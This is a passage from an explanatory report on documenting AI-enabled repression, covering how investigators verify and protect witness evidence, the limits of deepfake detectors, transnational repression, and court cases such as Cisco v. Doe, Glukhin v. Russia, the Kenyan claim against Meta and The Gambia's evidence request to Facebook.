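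Anthropic's chapter on conventional weapons, published two months after the study, describes three cases from China, two from Russia and one from Yemen, but none from Nigeria. The company may have missed Boko Haram's accounts, or found them and published other cases. Fighters may also have used Claude less than other models. Anthropic could search its logs for activity that matches the interviews, which would test both Juelich's findings and the company's ability to detect such use.

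## How is remote evidence checked without exposing the people behind it?

If a researcher withholds the names of the former Boko Haram members she interviewed, readers have to trust her account of what they said. Video from a closed country raises a similar problem. Suppose a woman in Tehran films from her balcony as police arrest a neighbour, then sends the clip to an investigator abroad. The file may contain hidden information, called metadata, such as the time, the model of her phone and the coordinates of her building. Metadata helps to show that the clip is genuine, but police could also use it to find her.

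Deleting the metadata isn't enough, because the picture itself shows where the camera was. Reuters probably put nobody in new danger when it published the camera's coordinates for the Minab missile video, because an Iranian news agency had released the clip. Publishing the coordinates of the woman's clip would effectively reveal her address.

Some witnesses protect themselves by recording less. During the crackdown on Iranian protesters in January 2026, people in Shiraz photographed pools of blood on a pavement and sent the pictures to WITNESS, an organisation that defends video and photographic evidence of human rights abuses. Each picture showed only the ground, because raising the phone higher might have attracted attention, according to Alimardani and Rigot (2026) in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*. Without a building or street sign in the picture, an outsider has little to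 compare with a map to check where it was taken.

Courts want the details that these witnesses leave out. According to The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters*, the International Criminal Court's technical protocol requires digital evidence to come with the identity of its source, its original author and recipient, and its chain of custody, which is a record of who has held the evidence and whether it has changed since it was collected. If the police obtained this record, they could use it to identify people to arrest.

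Even asking whether a document is genuine can expose the person who leaked it. In 2017 reporters at The Intercept showed the US government a copy of a secret intelligence report to verify it. Creases in the copy suggested someone had printed the report and carried it out of the building. Officials found that six people had printed it and only one of them, a contractor named Reality Winner, had email contact with the outlet from her work computer. A court sentenced her to more than five years in prison.

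### The Berkeley Protocol

The UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the best-known guide to this work, the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020; final edition 2022). The protocol sets out a method rather than recommending particular software, and investigators often repeat the steps as new material raises new questions.

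Before searching, investigators assess who might spy on them or attack the people they contact. They also work out which platforms local people use and who is missing from them. Where women share a phone with male relatives, for instance, they may say little online about sexual violence, so a search of social media will miss much of it. The team should also decide in advance who may see the data, who may receive copies, and when to delete it.

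Investigators then search for material and decide whether each item is worth keeping. OHCHR warns against collecting everything, because a team can end up holding personal information it doesn't know about and can't protect. But a platform may delete a violent video within hours, so a team that waits can lose the evidence.

To collect a video from a web page, an investigator records the page's address, saves its source code and captures the whole page as it appeared. OHCHR treats these three items as the minimum for evidence in court. The investigator should also save the video file, its metadata and any useful comments, and note who collected the material, when, and from which computer.

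Preservation means keeping one untouched original, called the evidentiary copy, and working only on other copies. OHCHR repeats computer specialists' usual advice to keep at least three copies on two types of storage, with one copy in a different place.

Verification covers the source, the file and the content. An investigator might ask whether the account that posted a clip usually posts from that city, whether anyone has edited the file, and whether the buildings, weather and shadows match the claimed place and time. OHCHR considers knowing who made an item helpful but not generally essential, since there are other ways to authenticate it. This is important for witnesses in closed countries. If five strangers filmed the same arrest from different angles, an investigator may be able to confirm it without identifying any of them.

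During analysis, investigators combine the items, for example by mapping incidents or tracing links between officials. They should test more than one explanation. Combining data also risks what OHCHR calls the mosaic effect, in which several harmless details together identify a person. One post might reveal the view from the woman's balcony, another the week she moved in, and a third her employer's logo.

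### What a hash can prove

A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. The common SHA-256 method always produces 64 characters, whether the file is one word or a two-hour film. The same file always gives the same hash, but even the smallest change to the file gives a completely different one. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

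If an investigator records the hash of the balcony clip on the day it arrives and calculates the same hash three years later, the file has not changed. The match doesn't show that the arrest happened, because the video could have been fabricated or edited before the investigator received it. Anyone who can alter the file may also be able to replace a hash stored beside it, so it is safer to leave a copy of the hash with another organisation.

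Protecting a source usually requires changing the file. If an investigator blurs a face or removes the coordinates, the file's hash no longer matches the original's. The best solution is to store the original and its hash securely, give the redacted copy its own hash, and log every change. The public sees the redacted copy, and a judge may be able to examine the original in private.

An investigator could also publish the original's hash, to prove later that the organisation already had the file at that point. This is dangerous because police who seize the woman's phone can calculate the hash of every video on it and look for a match. Adding a long secret random number to the data before hashing it prevents this.

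Alimardani and Rigot recommend apps such as ProofMode and Tella, which let witnesses record and encrypt evidence and choose which identifying data to attach. But guards at Iranian checkpoints searched phones in January 2026 and detained anyone who had protest footage. Encryption is much less useful if an officer can force the owner to unlock the phone.

### Saving what platforms delete

Social media companies remove violent videos, and their software can't always distinguish terrorist propaganda from a witness's record of a bombing. In 2017 YouTube deleted large amounts of material from the Syrian war. By 2021 the Syrian Archive, now part of the non-profit Mnemonic, had helped restore more than 650,000 videos, Rudaw reported, but these were only a fraction of what had disappeared.

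Mnemonic copies material before it disappears and stores it in an archive that investigators can search. The archive therefore preserves some evidence that nobody recognised as important when it was first posted. Mnemonic can also compare its collection with what is still online to identify deletions, and ask companies to reverse them. Courts and other investigators can request particular items.

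A witness may delete a video because the police have started arresting people who post such things. An archive that copied the video the day before then holds something she wanted to erase. Keeping copies in several countries protects the evidence if someone attacks one server, but each extra copy can also leak. An archive therefore needs strict limits on access and a way for frightened uploaders to ask it to hide or delete what they posted.

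### Fakes and false accusations of fakery

The fake satellite image of a destroyed American radar was fairly easy to expose. The Tehran Times, a state-aligned newspaper, posted "before" and "after" pictures that it said showed a base in Qatar. DW found that the post had more than 950,000 views. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* traced the "before" picture to a Google Maps image of the US Fifth Fleet's base in Manama, Bahrain. The "after" picture was an AI-altered version of the same image, which was a year old according to Taipei Times (2026). Because the original was public, fact-checkers could publish all their evidence without putting anyone at risk.

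Genuine pictures can be harder to defend. Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of freshly dug graves for the Minab victims, and some opposition accounts abroad quickly called it AI-generated. Gemini and Grok also misidentified it, reportedly placing the graves in Turkey or Indonesia. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493*, researchers confirmed the location using satellite images and other visual evidence. This is an especially good way to check a photograph because it requires nothing from the person who took it.

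In March 2026, Grok also reportedly dismissed a real video of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as a deepfake. Atherton lists the video as "proof-of-life", and Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* notes that Grok's mistakes fuelled rumours about where Netanyahu was. Grok had already struggled to check facts during the Israel–Iran conflict of June 2025, according to an analysis of more than 100,000 X posts cited in AAP FactCheck's *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot Grok*.

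Newsrooms also make the opposite mistake. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) groups footage of a blast at Tehran's Evin prison with the synthetic media of the June 2025 war. The clip was on social media within an hour, and both Sky News and the BBC shared it.

People have also begun to fabricate technical evidence that real photographs are fake. In March 2026 the photojournalist Erfan Kouchari took pictures of victims of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran. A user on X then posted coloured "heatmaps" and outputs from Gemini and ChatGPT, and claimed the pictures were very probably AI-generated. For *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*, anlen and Alimardani (2026) showed the heatmaps to two specialists. Both found them unlike real forensic images, and one thought AI had generated them.

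Kouchari answered by posting his original files beside the edited versions. A second photographer, Hamid Vakili, had captured the scene seconds later from another position. This is strong evidence that the pictures were genuine. But Kouchari could answer in public because he worked openly for a state-affiliated outlet. An anonymous witness who had filmed police shooting protesters could not have safely released the original files.

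In 2018 researchers coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage guilty people gain when they can plausibly dismiss real evidence as fake. False accusations of fakery help governments, but they can also hurt people who have no institution behind them. Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced within Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family when Bluesky users decided he was an AI creation, and he spent hours insisting that he was real. The users' evidence was garbled English lettering on his blanket, which is common on cheap textiles.

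Fake evidence of real atrocities makes this worse. PolitiFact reported that Iran's embassy in Austria posted an AI-generated picture of a child's bloody backpack and linked it to the Minab strike. In April 2026, a pro-Israel commentator posted an AI-generated image of blood-soaked streets in Tehran and said it showed the January massacres. Both events killed people, but anyone who wants to deny them can now point to a fake that fact-checkers have exposed.

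### How well do detection tools work?

Software that looks for traces of AI generation needs no information about the witness, but it is much less reliable on the files that witnesses actually send. Messaging apps compress video, which removes some of the fine detail that detectors depend on. In *FaceForensics++* (2019), Rössler and colleagues found that their best detector was right about 99 percent of the time on uncompressed video but only 81 percent on heavily compressed video. Both fakes and detectors have changed a great deal since then.

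In a newer test, *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra and colleagues used deepfakes that had circulated online in 2024, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. They reported that, compared with earlier tests, freely available detectors' results on a standard accuracy score were 50 percent lower for video, 48 percent lower for audio and 45 percent lower for images. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts.

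There is less evidence about particular languages and faces. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 801* describes detectors that were less accurate on non-Western material because their developers relied mainly on English speech and Western faces. The entry rests on one news report from 2024 and gives no error rates, so we can't tell from it how large the gap was or whether it has closed. It is still a good reason not to trust a detector on Tigrinya audio until somebody has tested it on Tigrinya.

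Even a fairly accurate detector can wrongly discredit many witnesses. Suppose investigators receive 1,000 clips, of which 950 are genuine and 50 are fake, and their detector is right 90 percent of the time on both kinds. It will flag 45 of the fake clips and 95 of the genuine ones as fake, so about two-thirds of the clips it flags will be genuine.

Misusing detectors causes further errors. In March 2026, a group calling itself the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute claimed that a New York Times photograph of crowds in Tehran showed signs of manipulation. It had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post instead of the original image, and screenshots add their own compression marks. The group's thread got more than 600,000 views. A detector's result is best treated as a reason to examine a clip more closely, and is not enough on its own to reject it.

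### Consent and reprisals

OHCHR advises investigators to include identifying details in their analysis only if the person consents and the details serve a direct investigative purpose. To give informed consent, the woman on the balcony needs to know who will see her clip, where it may end up, and what could happen to her. If she agrees to a news story, she hasn't agreed to a court case in which defence lawyers may learn her name. She also can't consent for her neighbour or the passers-by in the video.

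Contacting a witness can be dangerous, because a message from a foreign organisation may still be on the witness's phone when guards search it. Police in Xinjiang had flagged Ms. T over calls from a foreign number. If Human Rights Watch had called her instead of her sister abroad, it would have made the same kind of call that led to her detention.

Witnesses who have left the country can speak more freely, but their families often can't leave. CIVICUS Lens' *Transnational repression* reports that ICIJ interviewed 105 Chinese exiles in 23 countries. Half said that the authorities had interrogated or intimidated their relatives in China, often within hours of a protest abroad. China had already targeted the interviewees, so the figure does not apply to all Chinese exiles. In Hong Kong, the father of the exiled activist Anna Kwok received an eight-month sentence under national security laws.

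An exile can consent to a risk to herself, but her parents may suffer reprisals without ever having heard of the investigation. Investigators should therefore ask about relatives before recording an interview, and discuss whether the authorities could recognise her from her story even without her name.

Exiles are also in danger. Between 2014 and 2024, 48 governments physically targeted people in 103 other countries, according to Freedom House data cited in *The Golden Age of Transnational Repression* (2025). The count excludes spyware and threats by phone. The Council on Foreign Relations article *Democracies Are Scrambling to Respond as Transnational Repression Worsens* suggests that at least ten cases go unreported for each one that becomes public, but this is a guess based on conversations with victims.

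Spyware on an exile's phone can expose the people she meets. Carine Kanimba campaigned from abroad for the release of her father, the Rwandan dissident Paul Rusesabagina. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Silenced by Surveillance* reports that Pegasus, a program that gives its operator complete access to a phone, was probably running on hers while she met European officials, including Belgium's foreign minister. If she had been meeting a secret witness, the operator could have listened to that conversation too.

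Attackers may also try to take the phone by force. In January 2025 armed men briefly abducted Maria Sarungi Tsehai, an exiled critic of Tanzania's president, in Nairobi. They assaulted her and tried to get into her phone, according to *Authoritarian Collaboration Fueled Transnational Repression in 2025* (2026). Her political movement blamed Tanzanian security agents. An investigator can limit the damage from such an attack by keeping sources' names off phones and setting messages to delete themselves, though this may erase part of the chain-of-custody record.

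### Local helpers and people who watch the footage

Foreign organisations often depend on local people to find witnesses, translate interviews and explain what a video shows. These helpers may face prison, a much more serious risk than the legal problems the foreign staff may face. Because the helpers stay anonymous, only the organisation is named on the report and can receive prizes and grants for it. OHCHR's rule is to credit everyone who takes part if it is safe and they want to be credited.

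That rule is sensible, but it doesn't solve the hardest cases, because the people who take the greatest risks are the least able to accept credit. An organisation can still let helpers choose a pseudonym, share control with them over what it publishes, and pay for legal help or relocation as well as hours worked. It could also keep a private record of each helper's contribution for job applications after they leave the country, though that record would need the same protection as a witness's name.

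Crediting helpers by name can expose them to attacks. A Tigrayan human rights defender whom Alimardani and Rigot call Almaz said that opponents edited pictures and videos to discredit her during the war in Ethiopia. Some helpers may therefore prefer to stay anonymous even when the police cannot reach them.

Reviewing footage can also cause psychological harm. In *Witnessing images of extreme violence* (2014), Feinstein and colleagues surveyed 116 journalists who handled material sent in by the public. The more often they saw violent images, the more symptoms of anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress they reported, and the more alcohol they drank. A survey at one point in time can't prove that the images were the cause, but that explanation is plausible and fits what OHCHR calls secondary trauma.

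OHCHR advises investigators to turn off the sound on a first viewing, make the picture smaller, and cover the injured person while studying the background. Colleagues should label graphic files before sharing them, work in pairs and avoid watching alone late at night. These precautions also protect witnesses, since an exhausted investigator is more likely to forget to blur a face or to send a file to the wrong person.

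### When to withhold a finding

OHCHR advises investigators to leave out or redact material that could endanger sources, witnesses, victims or their communities, and to explain any redactions and gaps. Usually this means publishing the finding without the dangerous detail. The investigator with the balcony clip could name the district and the week of the arrest, omit the coordinates, and describe the video without showing it.

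It helps to estimate how many people could have been the source. A careful description may be safe if 300 flats overlook the street, but if only four do and the police can find out who was at home, the description alone could identify the source. Similarly, quoting a leaked document from a meeting of five officials gives the police five suspects, and phone records may quickly reduce them to one.

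An investigator should withhold the whole finding if any useful version of it would identify a source who hasn't accepted that risk. They should also withhold it if the source withdraws consent before publication, or if arrests have made the situation much more dangerous and nobody can reach the source to ask again. Often the investigator only needs to delay publication, preserving the evidence until the source has left the country or a second, safer source has confirmed the story.

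Keeping a case quiet can also harm the victim, and investigators should not assume that victims always prefer anonymity. The neighbour is still in prison, and publicity might help to free him. Some families want the world to know the names of their dead, and the Human Rights Activists News Agency has compiled a 1,350-page record of the January crackdown in Iran that includes names.

Errors in withheld evidence are also harder to correct. Human Rights Watch's mistake about Face++ was discovered because it had named the product and Megvii could reply. If an organisation publishes only its conclusion, nobody outside can find such an error. It should therefore let an independent specialist examine the full evidence in confidence, and tell readers it has done so.

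## What can courts in other countries establish?

A judge can order a defendant to hand over records, whereas an independent specialist checking an organisation's evidence sees only what the organisation has managed to collect. If the man arrested after a false face recognition match could sue the company that sold the police their software, his lawyers might obtain the contract, the engineers' emails and perhaps the log of the match itself. Journalists cannot force a company to produce these records, and a leak usually contains only what one insider could copy.

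Courts can also make people testify. A company can ignore a reporter, but a manager ordered to testify has to answer the other side's lawyers and risks prosecution for lying. After hearing both sides, the judges decide which facts the evidence proves and explain why. They can then order compensation, which newspapers and incident databases can't.

Before a court in another country can establish anything, someone has to bring a claim that it can hear. The court needs jurisdiction, meaning authority over the defendant and the dispute, which usually requires some connection to the country. The claimant also needs a legal basis, because a court with jurisdiction can still find that no law lets the victim sue.

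State immunity is a further obstacle. It generally stops one country's courts from judging another country's government for acts such as policing and war, which is one reason victims of a foreign police force may sue its suppliers instead. English law, for example, makes an exception for some claims over injuries caused in Britain, and in 2022 the High Court in London let a Saudi dissident living there sue Saudi Arabia over spyware on his phones.

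The accused also usually hold the best evidence. In American civil cases, a plaintiff often can't demand it until a judge has rejected the defendant's request to dismiss the case. Someone who needs a company's files to show what it did may therefore lose before seeing any of them.

### Cisco and the Golden Shield

A lawsuit against Cisco, an American maker of networking equipment, lasted 15 years without a trial. Thirteen Chinese nationals and an American citizen, Charles Lee, sued the company and two of its executives in California in 2011, according to Oyez's summary of *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I*. The plaintiffs practiced Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese Communist Party banned in 1999. Several used the name "Doe", which let them sue without identifying themselves publicly.

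The plaintiffs in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* alleged that Cisco had helped to design and build the Golden Shield, China's national system for monitoring internet use. According to the dissenting opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's 2026 decision, their complaint alleges that Chinese engineers lacked the skills to build the system, that the Chinese Communist Party chose Cisco in 2001 to submit designs, and that Cisco engineers in San Jose then developed tools to identify Falun Gong practitioners from their online activity. It also alleges that Cisco's brochures at Chinese trade shows advertised its products as useful for *douzheng*, the party's word for its violent campaigns against Falun Gong.

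The Golden Shield was surveillance technology, not AI in today's sense. It allegedly monitored internet traffic and stored people's addresses, browsing histories and family details. The closest thing to AI in the complaint is a video surveillance system that Cisco allegedly created later, which worked with face recognition to identify practitioners at protests. The case still matters for AI-enabled harm because a company that sells face recognition software to a government could face the same kind of claim.

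The plaintiffs also described an unusually specific link between the system and their treatment. Scheffer (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, quotes a brief in which they said interrogators had used information from the Golden Shield while torturing them. Officials who poured ice water on one man allegedly mentioned his emails and a Falun Gong website he had created anonymously.

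If that is true, it is good evidence that the police had been monitoring him, since few people would have known who ran the website. But an informer or a seized computer could also have revealed his name. Even if the information came from the Golden Shield, a court would need to establish which parts of the system Cisco had built and what the company knew about their use.

A trial could have examined these questions, but the case never reached one. Cisco asked the courts to dismiss it, so the judges had to assume the allegations were true and decide whether the law allowed anyone to sue over them. No court has decided whether Cisco did what the plaintiffs allege.

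### Fifteen years of argument about one sentence

The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute, a one-sentence law from 1789 that gives American federal courts jurisdiction over lawsuits by foreigners for wrongs "committed in violation of the law of nations", an old name for international law. Congress passed it after assaults on foreign diplomats in the United States caused trouble with other governments, and for almost 200 years hardly anyone used it. In 1980 an appeals court let foreign plaintiffs use it to sue a foreigner for torture, and human rights lawyers began to bring similar cases.

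The Supreme Court first interpreted the statute in 2004, in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain*. It held that the statute did not itself give anyone a right to sue, but that judges could recognise one in a few cases. The plaintiff had to show that the defendant had broken a clearly defined and widely accepted rule of international law, and that allowing the lawsuit would be prudent.

Later rulings made this harder. White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that in 2013 the Court required a connection to the United States, in 2018 it excluded foreign corporations, and in 2021 it held that general corporate activity in the country was not a strong enough connection. The Falun Gong plaintiffs had a better chance than most because they sued an American company over work it allegedly did in California.

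A district judge dismissed their case in 2014. An appeals court revived the main claims in 2023 and declined to reconsider in 2024, although six of its judges objected. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to hear the case and ruled 6–3 for Cisco on June 23.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion held that courts may not create any new rights to sue under the statute. One reason was that these cases can affect foreign policy, since even a case against an American company can require a judge to decide whether a foreign government tortured people. The other was that the Constitution leaves it to Congress to create rights to sue. Since 2004 the Court had nearly stopped creating them in other areas of law, and it now refuses if there is even one sound reason to leave the decision to Congress. According to the majority, cases about international law always provide such a reason.

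The plaintiffs had accused Cisco of helping China commit the violations, not of committing them itself. Because victims can't sue under the statute for the violations, the majority concluded that they can't sue anyone for helping to commit them either. It left open only claims that correspond to three offences known in the 18th century: piracy, attacks on the rights of ambassadors, and violations of safe conduct, which is an official promise of safe passage.

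Lee had also sued the two executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which lets victims sue an individual who "subjects" them to torture. The majority held that the act doesn't cover people who only assist a torturer. Two of the three dissenting justices, Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with that result, so the vote on this claim was eight to one.

In the main dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the majority had overruled *Sosa* without admitting it. She argued that if judges can hear claims about piracy under the statute, it is hard to see why they can't hear claims about torture or genocide. She also doubted that the case would harm relations with China. Congress and the State Department had already condemned the persecution of Falun Gong, and China was not a defendant and had not filed an objection, though it had filed one in an earlier lawsuit against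 Chinese officials. As of 2022, people had filed only about 300 lawsuits under the statute, and 52 had succeeded.

The majority's argument about Congress is stronger than its argument about foreign policy. Some lawsuits could cause a diplomatic crisis, but judges could have dismissed those individually, as Sotomayor proposed. But the US government had argued on Cisco's side, which makes it harder to say that the Court invented a foreign policy problem that the officials in charge of it did not see.

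### Which routes are left

*Complete Supreme Court victory for Cisco in landmark Alien Tort Statute case* (2026), an announcement by Cisco's law firm, Davis Polk, says that the ruling effectively ends the litigation. Other victims can still sue an individual under the 1991 act for torturing them or ordering the torture, but an American court is unlikely to have jurisdiction over a police officer in China. They could also ask Congress to give victims a clear right to sue companies that help a torturer, though a majority there would have to support such lawsuits.

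Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues who joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs, sees better prospects in state courts and abroad. Those courts can apply different laws, so the Supreme Court's reading of two federal statutes doesn't determine which cases they can hear. A plaintiff would still need to establish jurisdiction and may face time limits, since the Golden Shield contracts date from the early 2000s.

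American companies must still obey export controls and sanctions, so Scheffer's further claim that the ruling effectively cleared the way for them to enable repressive governments goes too far. But governments enforce those rules, and may have little interest in what happened to one prisoner. A Uyghur who believes that American equipment contributed to a detention in Xinjiang can no longer use the Alien Tort Statute to seek the supplier's files.

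The ruling may also reduce the number of settlements. Few plaintiffs won a final judgment under the statute, but many more settled, sometimes for millions of dollars. White & Case expects these payments to decline now that companies have less to fear from such claims. A settlement can help a victim pay for medical treatment, but it usually adds little to the public record because no judge rules on the facts.

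### Proving face recognition without police records

The European Court of Human Rights has dealt more directly with missing evidence. It hears complaints against countries that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights. By joining, a country agrees that the court can judge it, so state immunity doesn't prevent a claim.

The applicant in the European Court of Human Rights case *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) was Nikolay Glukhin, a Moscow resident. On August 23, 2019, he rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist whom the authorities had charged over peaceful protests. The figure held a banner saying that Kotov faced up to five years in prison. By the next day, a police anti-extremism unit had found photographs and a video of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel. Nothing in the images identified him, but by August 26 the police knew his name and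 address.

They arrested him at a metro station on August 30. A Moscow court fined him 20,000 roubles, then about €283, for not notifying the authorities of a one-person demonstration using a "quickly (de)assembled object", meaning the cardboard figure.

Glukhin said police had told him that the metro's face recognition cameras had identified him, but he had no document to prove this. The police report mentioned only "operational-search activities", and Russian courts dismissed his complaint about the methods used to find him. Russian law did not require the police to record their use of face recognition or to show any such record to the person concerned.

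The European judges therefore relied on indirect evidence. The police had identified a stranger from online images in less than two days, and never explained how. The judges asked the Russian government specifically about face recognition, and the government did not deny using it. The judges also cited a report by OVD-Info, a Russian human rights media project, on protesters whom police had tracked down after demonstrations. OVD-Info found that police often said they had "identified" someone in a video without explaining how, and never acknowledged in the paperwork that they had used face recognition.

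For the arrest in the metro, the judges had Glukhin's account of what the police told him. They also had the government's defence, which cited a decree that provided for metro cameras able to detect and identify wanted people. The judges read the citation as an implicit admission that the police had used such cameras to find him. Taking all the evidence together, they accepted that police had used face recognition to identify Glukhin and to locate him.

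That conclusion is reasonable but not certain. Someone who knew Glukhin could have given the police his name within two days, or the anti-extremism unit might already have had a file on him. The evidence about the metro arrest is weaker still, because the decree shows only what the cameras were meant to do, not whether they did it that morning. But Russia could have offered another explanation and chose not to. If the judges had required a police record, any government could have defeated such claims by not keeping one.

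The judges also needed to find only that the police had processed images of Glukhin's face to pursue him for a minor offence at a peaceful protest. They did not have to decide whether the police would have caught him without the software, which someone trying to show that AI caused the arrest would have to address. The case therefore established that the police arrested him and used face recognition on him, but not that he would otherwise have stayed free.

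On July 4, 2023, the court ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to privacy and freedom of expression. It awarded him €9,800 in damages and €6,400 for legal costs. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, points out that the judges called face recognition highly intrusive but did not prohibit it. They objected partly because Russian law had no detailed rules or strong safeguards, so a government with better rules might be able to defend a similar system.

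Few Russians can now benefit from the ruling. Russia stopped being a party to the Convention on September 16, 2022, and the court can consider only events before that date. The court could still decide Glukhin's case, even though the Russian government had stopped communicating with it in March 2022, but it couldn't hear the same complaint about an arrest made a month after Russia left. By September 2020, all of Moscow's roughly 175,000 surveillance cameras had live face recognition, so there may be many later cases that no court outside Russia can hear in this way.

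In June 2022 Russia passed a law to stop enforcing the court's new judgments, so Glukhin may never receive the money the court awarded him. The ruling is more useful as a precedent for other judges hearing cases against police who keep no accessible records. It can't directly help people in China, Iran or Ethiopia, because those countries have never been parties to the Convention.

### Facebook's algorithm and a killing in Ethiopia

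A case in Kenya concerns a different kind of AI and a private company, Facebook's owner Meta. Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor at Ethiopia's Bahir Dar University, was murdered in 2021 during the war centred on the Tigray region. Katiba Institute's *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case to stop Facebook spreading murder* (2025) links the killing to threats on Facebook and the publication of his home address.

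His son, Abrham Meareg, brought a claim against Meta in Kenya's High Court in December 2022. The other claimants are Fisseha Tekle, also from Ethiopia, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional law organisation. All three want a $2.4 billion fund for victims of hatred and violence allegedly incited on Facebook, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*.

The claimants allege that Facebook's recommendation systems amplified violent posts, according to The Star's *Meta can be sued in Kenya over posts related to Ethiopia violence* (2025). Recommendation systems predict which posts will interest each user and show those posts more prominently. They usually rely on machine learning, so this case is about AI in a sense that the Golden Shield case was not. The claimants allege that the software gave a larger audience to people who were threatening Meareg Amare, not that it chose him as a victim.

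To prove that the algorithm contributed to his death, the claimants would need to know who saw the posts and why. Someone who already followed the account that posted a threat might have seen it without the algorithm recommending it. The claimants would also need evidence that the killers had seen the posts or heard about them from someone who had. Outsiders may be able to count a post's comments and shares, but Meta is much more likely to have records of which users its system showed the post to.

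It would be harder to show that he would have survived without the algorithm. He was a respected professor at a local university, so people who wanted to kill him might have found his home without Facebook. But strangers might never have thought of attacking him if the posts had not reached them. A judge could decide between these possibilities only with evidence about the attackers, who may be out of reach in Ethiopia.

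The parties have so far argued about jurisdiction. Meta said that Kenyan courts could not hear a case against a company not registered in Kenya. Amnesty International's *Kenya* (2024) gives the claimants' reply that Facebook's moderation of Ethiopian content was based in Kenya, that many Kenyans use the platform, and that Tekle lives in Kenya because it isn't safe for him to return to Ethiopia. Amnesty supports the claimants and is one of seven organisations that joined the case as interested parties.

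On April 3, 2025, the High Court ruled that the case could go ahead. The ruling could matter to victims elsewhere, because technology companies often do their moderation or technical work outside the country where the harm happens. Amnesty International (2025) notes that companies can otherwise use their terms of service to restrict where people may sue them. A victim who can't safely go to court at home may have a better chance in a neighbouring country where the company has workers or contractors.

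The ruling did not decide whether Facebook's algorithm had promoted the threats or contributed to the murder, and as of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided either question. An order for Meta to disclose how its system distributed the posts would be the most valuable result for the public record, even if the judges eventually found that the killers acted for other reasons.

### Asking an American court for evidence

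People involved in a case abroad can also seek documents from an American company without suing it. Under Section 1782, a federal law, a judge can order a person or company to testify or produce documents for use in a foreign or international tribunal. Any "interested person" can apply. The judge has considerable discretion to refuse, according to Just Security's *Q&A on Court Ordering Facebook to Disclose Content on Myanmar Genocide*.

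The Gambia used this law to seek Facebook's records about Myanmar. It had brought a case at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, accusing Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. In 2018 Facebook had removed hundreds of pages and accounts, many of which it linked to Myanmar's military, and kept copies of them. Some hid their connection to the army by using names such as "Beauty and Classic". The first batch it removed that August had almost 12 million followers.

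In June 2020 The Gambia asked a court in Washington for 12 categories of material from accounts linked to Myanmar officials, records of Facebook's internal investigation, and a company representative to question under oath. It wanted to show that officials had spread hatred of the Rohingya. The request therefore mainly concerned who had written or coordinated the posts, rather than how Facebook's algorithm had ranked them.

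A magistrate judge, Zia Faruqui, granted much of the request in September 2021 (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Republic of the Gambia v. Facebook, Inc* (2021)). He ordered Facebook to produce the deleted content and the unprivileged records of its investigation, but refused to order the questioning because he found it too burdensome. Facebook objected, and a more senior judge, James Boasberg, took up the case. By then the company had agreed to hand over public posts and their metadata, so the main remaining dispute was over private pages and messages.

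On December 3, 2021, Boasberg ruled for Facebook and cancelled the order to release the private material. His opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Republic of The Gambia v. Facebook, Inc* (2021), is based on the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The act generally prohibits companies that carry electronic messages from disclosing copies they store "for purposes of backup protection". The Gambia argued that a copy can't be a backup once the original is gone. Boasberg disagreed, because people keep backups in case they lose the original.

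Boasberg also worried about the consequences of The Gambia's interpretation. If deleted messages had no protection, a company could close someone's account and then give the contents to anyone. This is a serious concern for people pursued by repressive governments, because a rule that made it easy to obtain Burmese officers' messages might also help a hostile government obtain an exiled journalist's messages. But the same law protects officials who may have used private messages to organise atrocities. Mealey's (2022) reports that Boasberg refused to reconsider on March 3, 2022.

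Facebook had argued that foreign governments should use other channels, such as treaties under which countries help each other obtain evidence. A 2018 law also lets governments request messages directly from American companies if they have an agreement with the United States, but most don't. Both channels are for governments, so a victim or a human rights group would have to persuade a government to make the request.

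Lawyers might one day use Section 1782 to seek an AI company's logs, such as the conversations in which Iranian units used Claude to profile dissidents. Boasberg's reasoning could give the company grounds to refuse, even if it had already banned the accounts. But his ruling doesn't bind other judges, and a court would first have to decide whether the 1986 act protects a conversation with a chatbot as it does a message between two people.

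By the time of Boasberg's ruling, Facebook had given about 1.5 million pages of documents to the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, a UN body that collects evidence for prosecutions. The Gambia gave the ICJ a sworn statement from a senior Meta executive, according to TRT World.

On November 19, 2026, the International Court of Justice ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide. AFP's *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026) reports that this was the first time the court had found a state guilty of genocide. The judgment, *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), has sections on the military's network of Facebook accounts, the UN mechanism's reports and Myanmar's failure to co-operate. Most of its examination of the facts concerns the military's operations against Rohingya villages, including killings, sexual violence and the destruction of homes. The Gambia won without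 the private messages it had sought from the court in Washington.

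## Can the number of unrecorded harms be estimated?

A court can rule only on cases that someone brings to it, so even a landmark judgment reveals little about how many similar cases nobody has reported. The number of cases in an incident database doesn't answer that question either, because it combines three quantities:

recorded cases = exposure × harm per exposure × reporting rate

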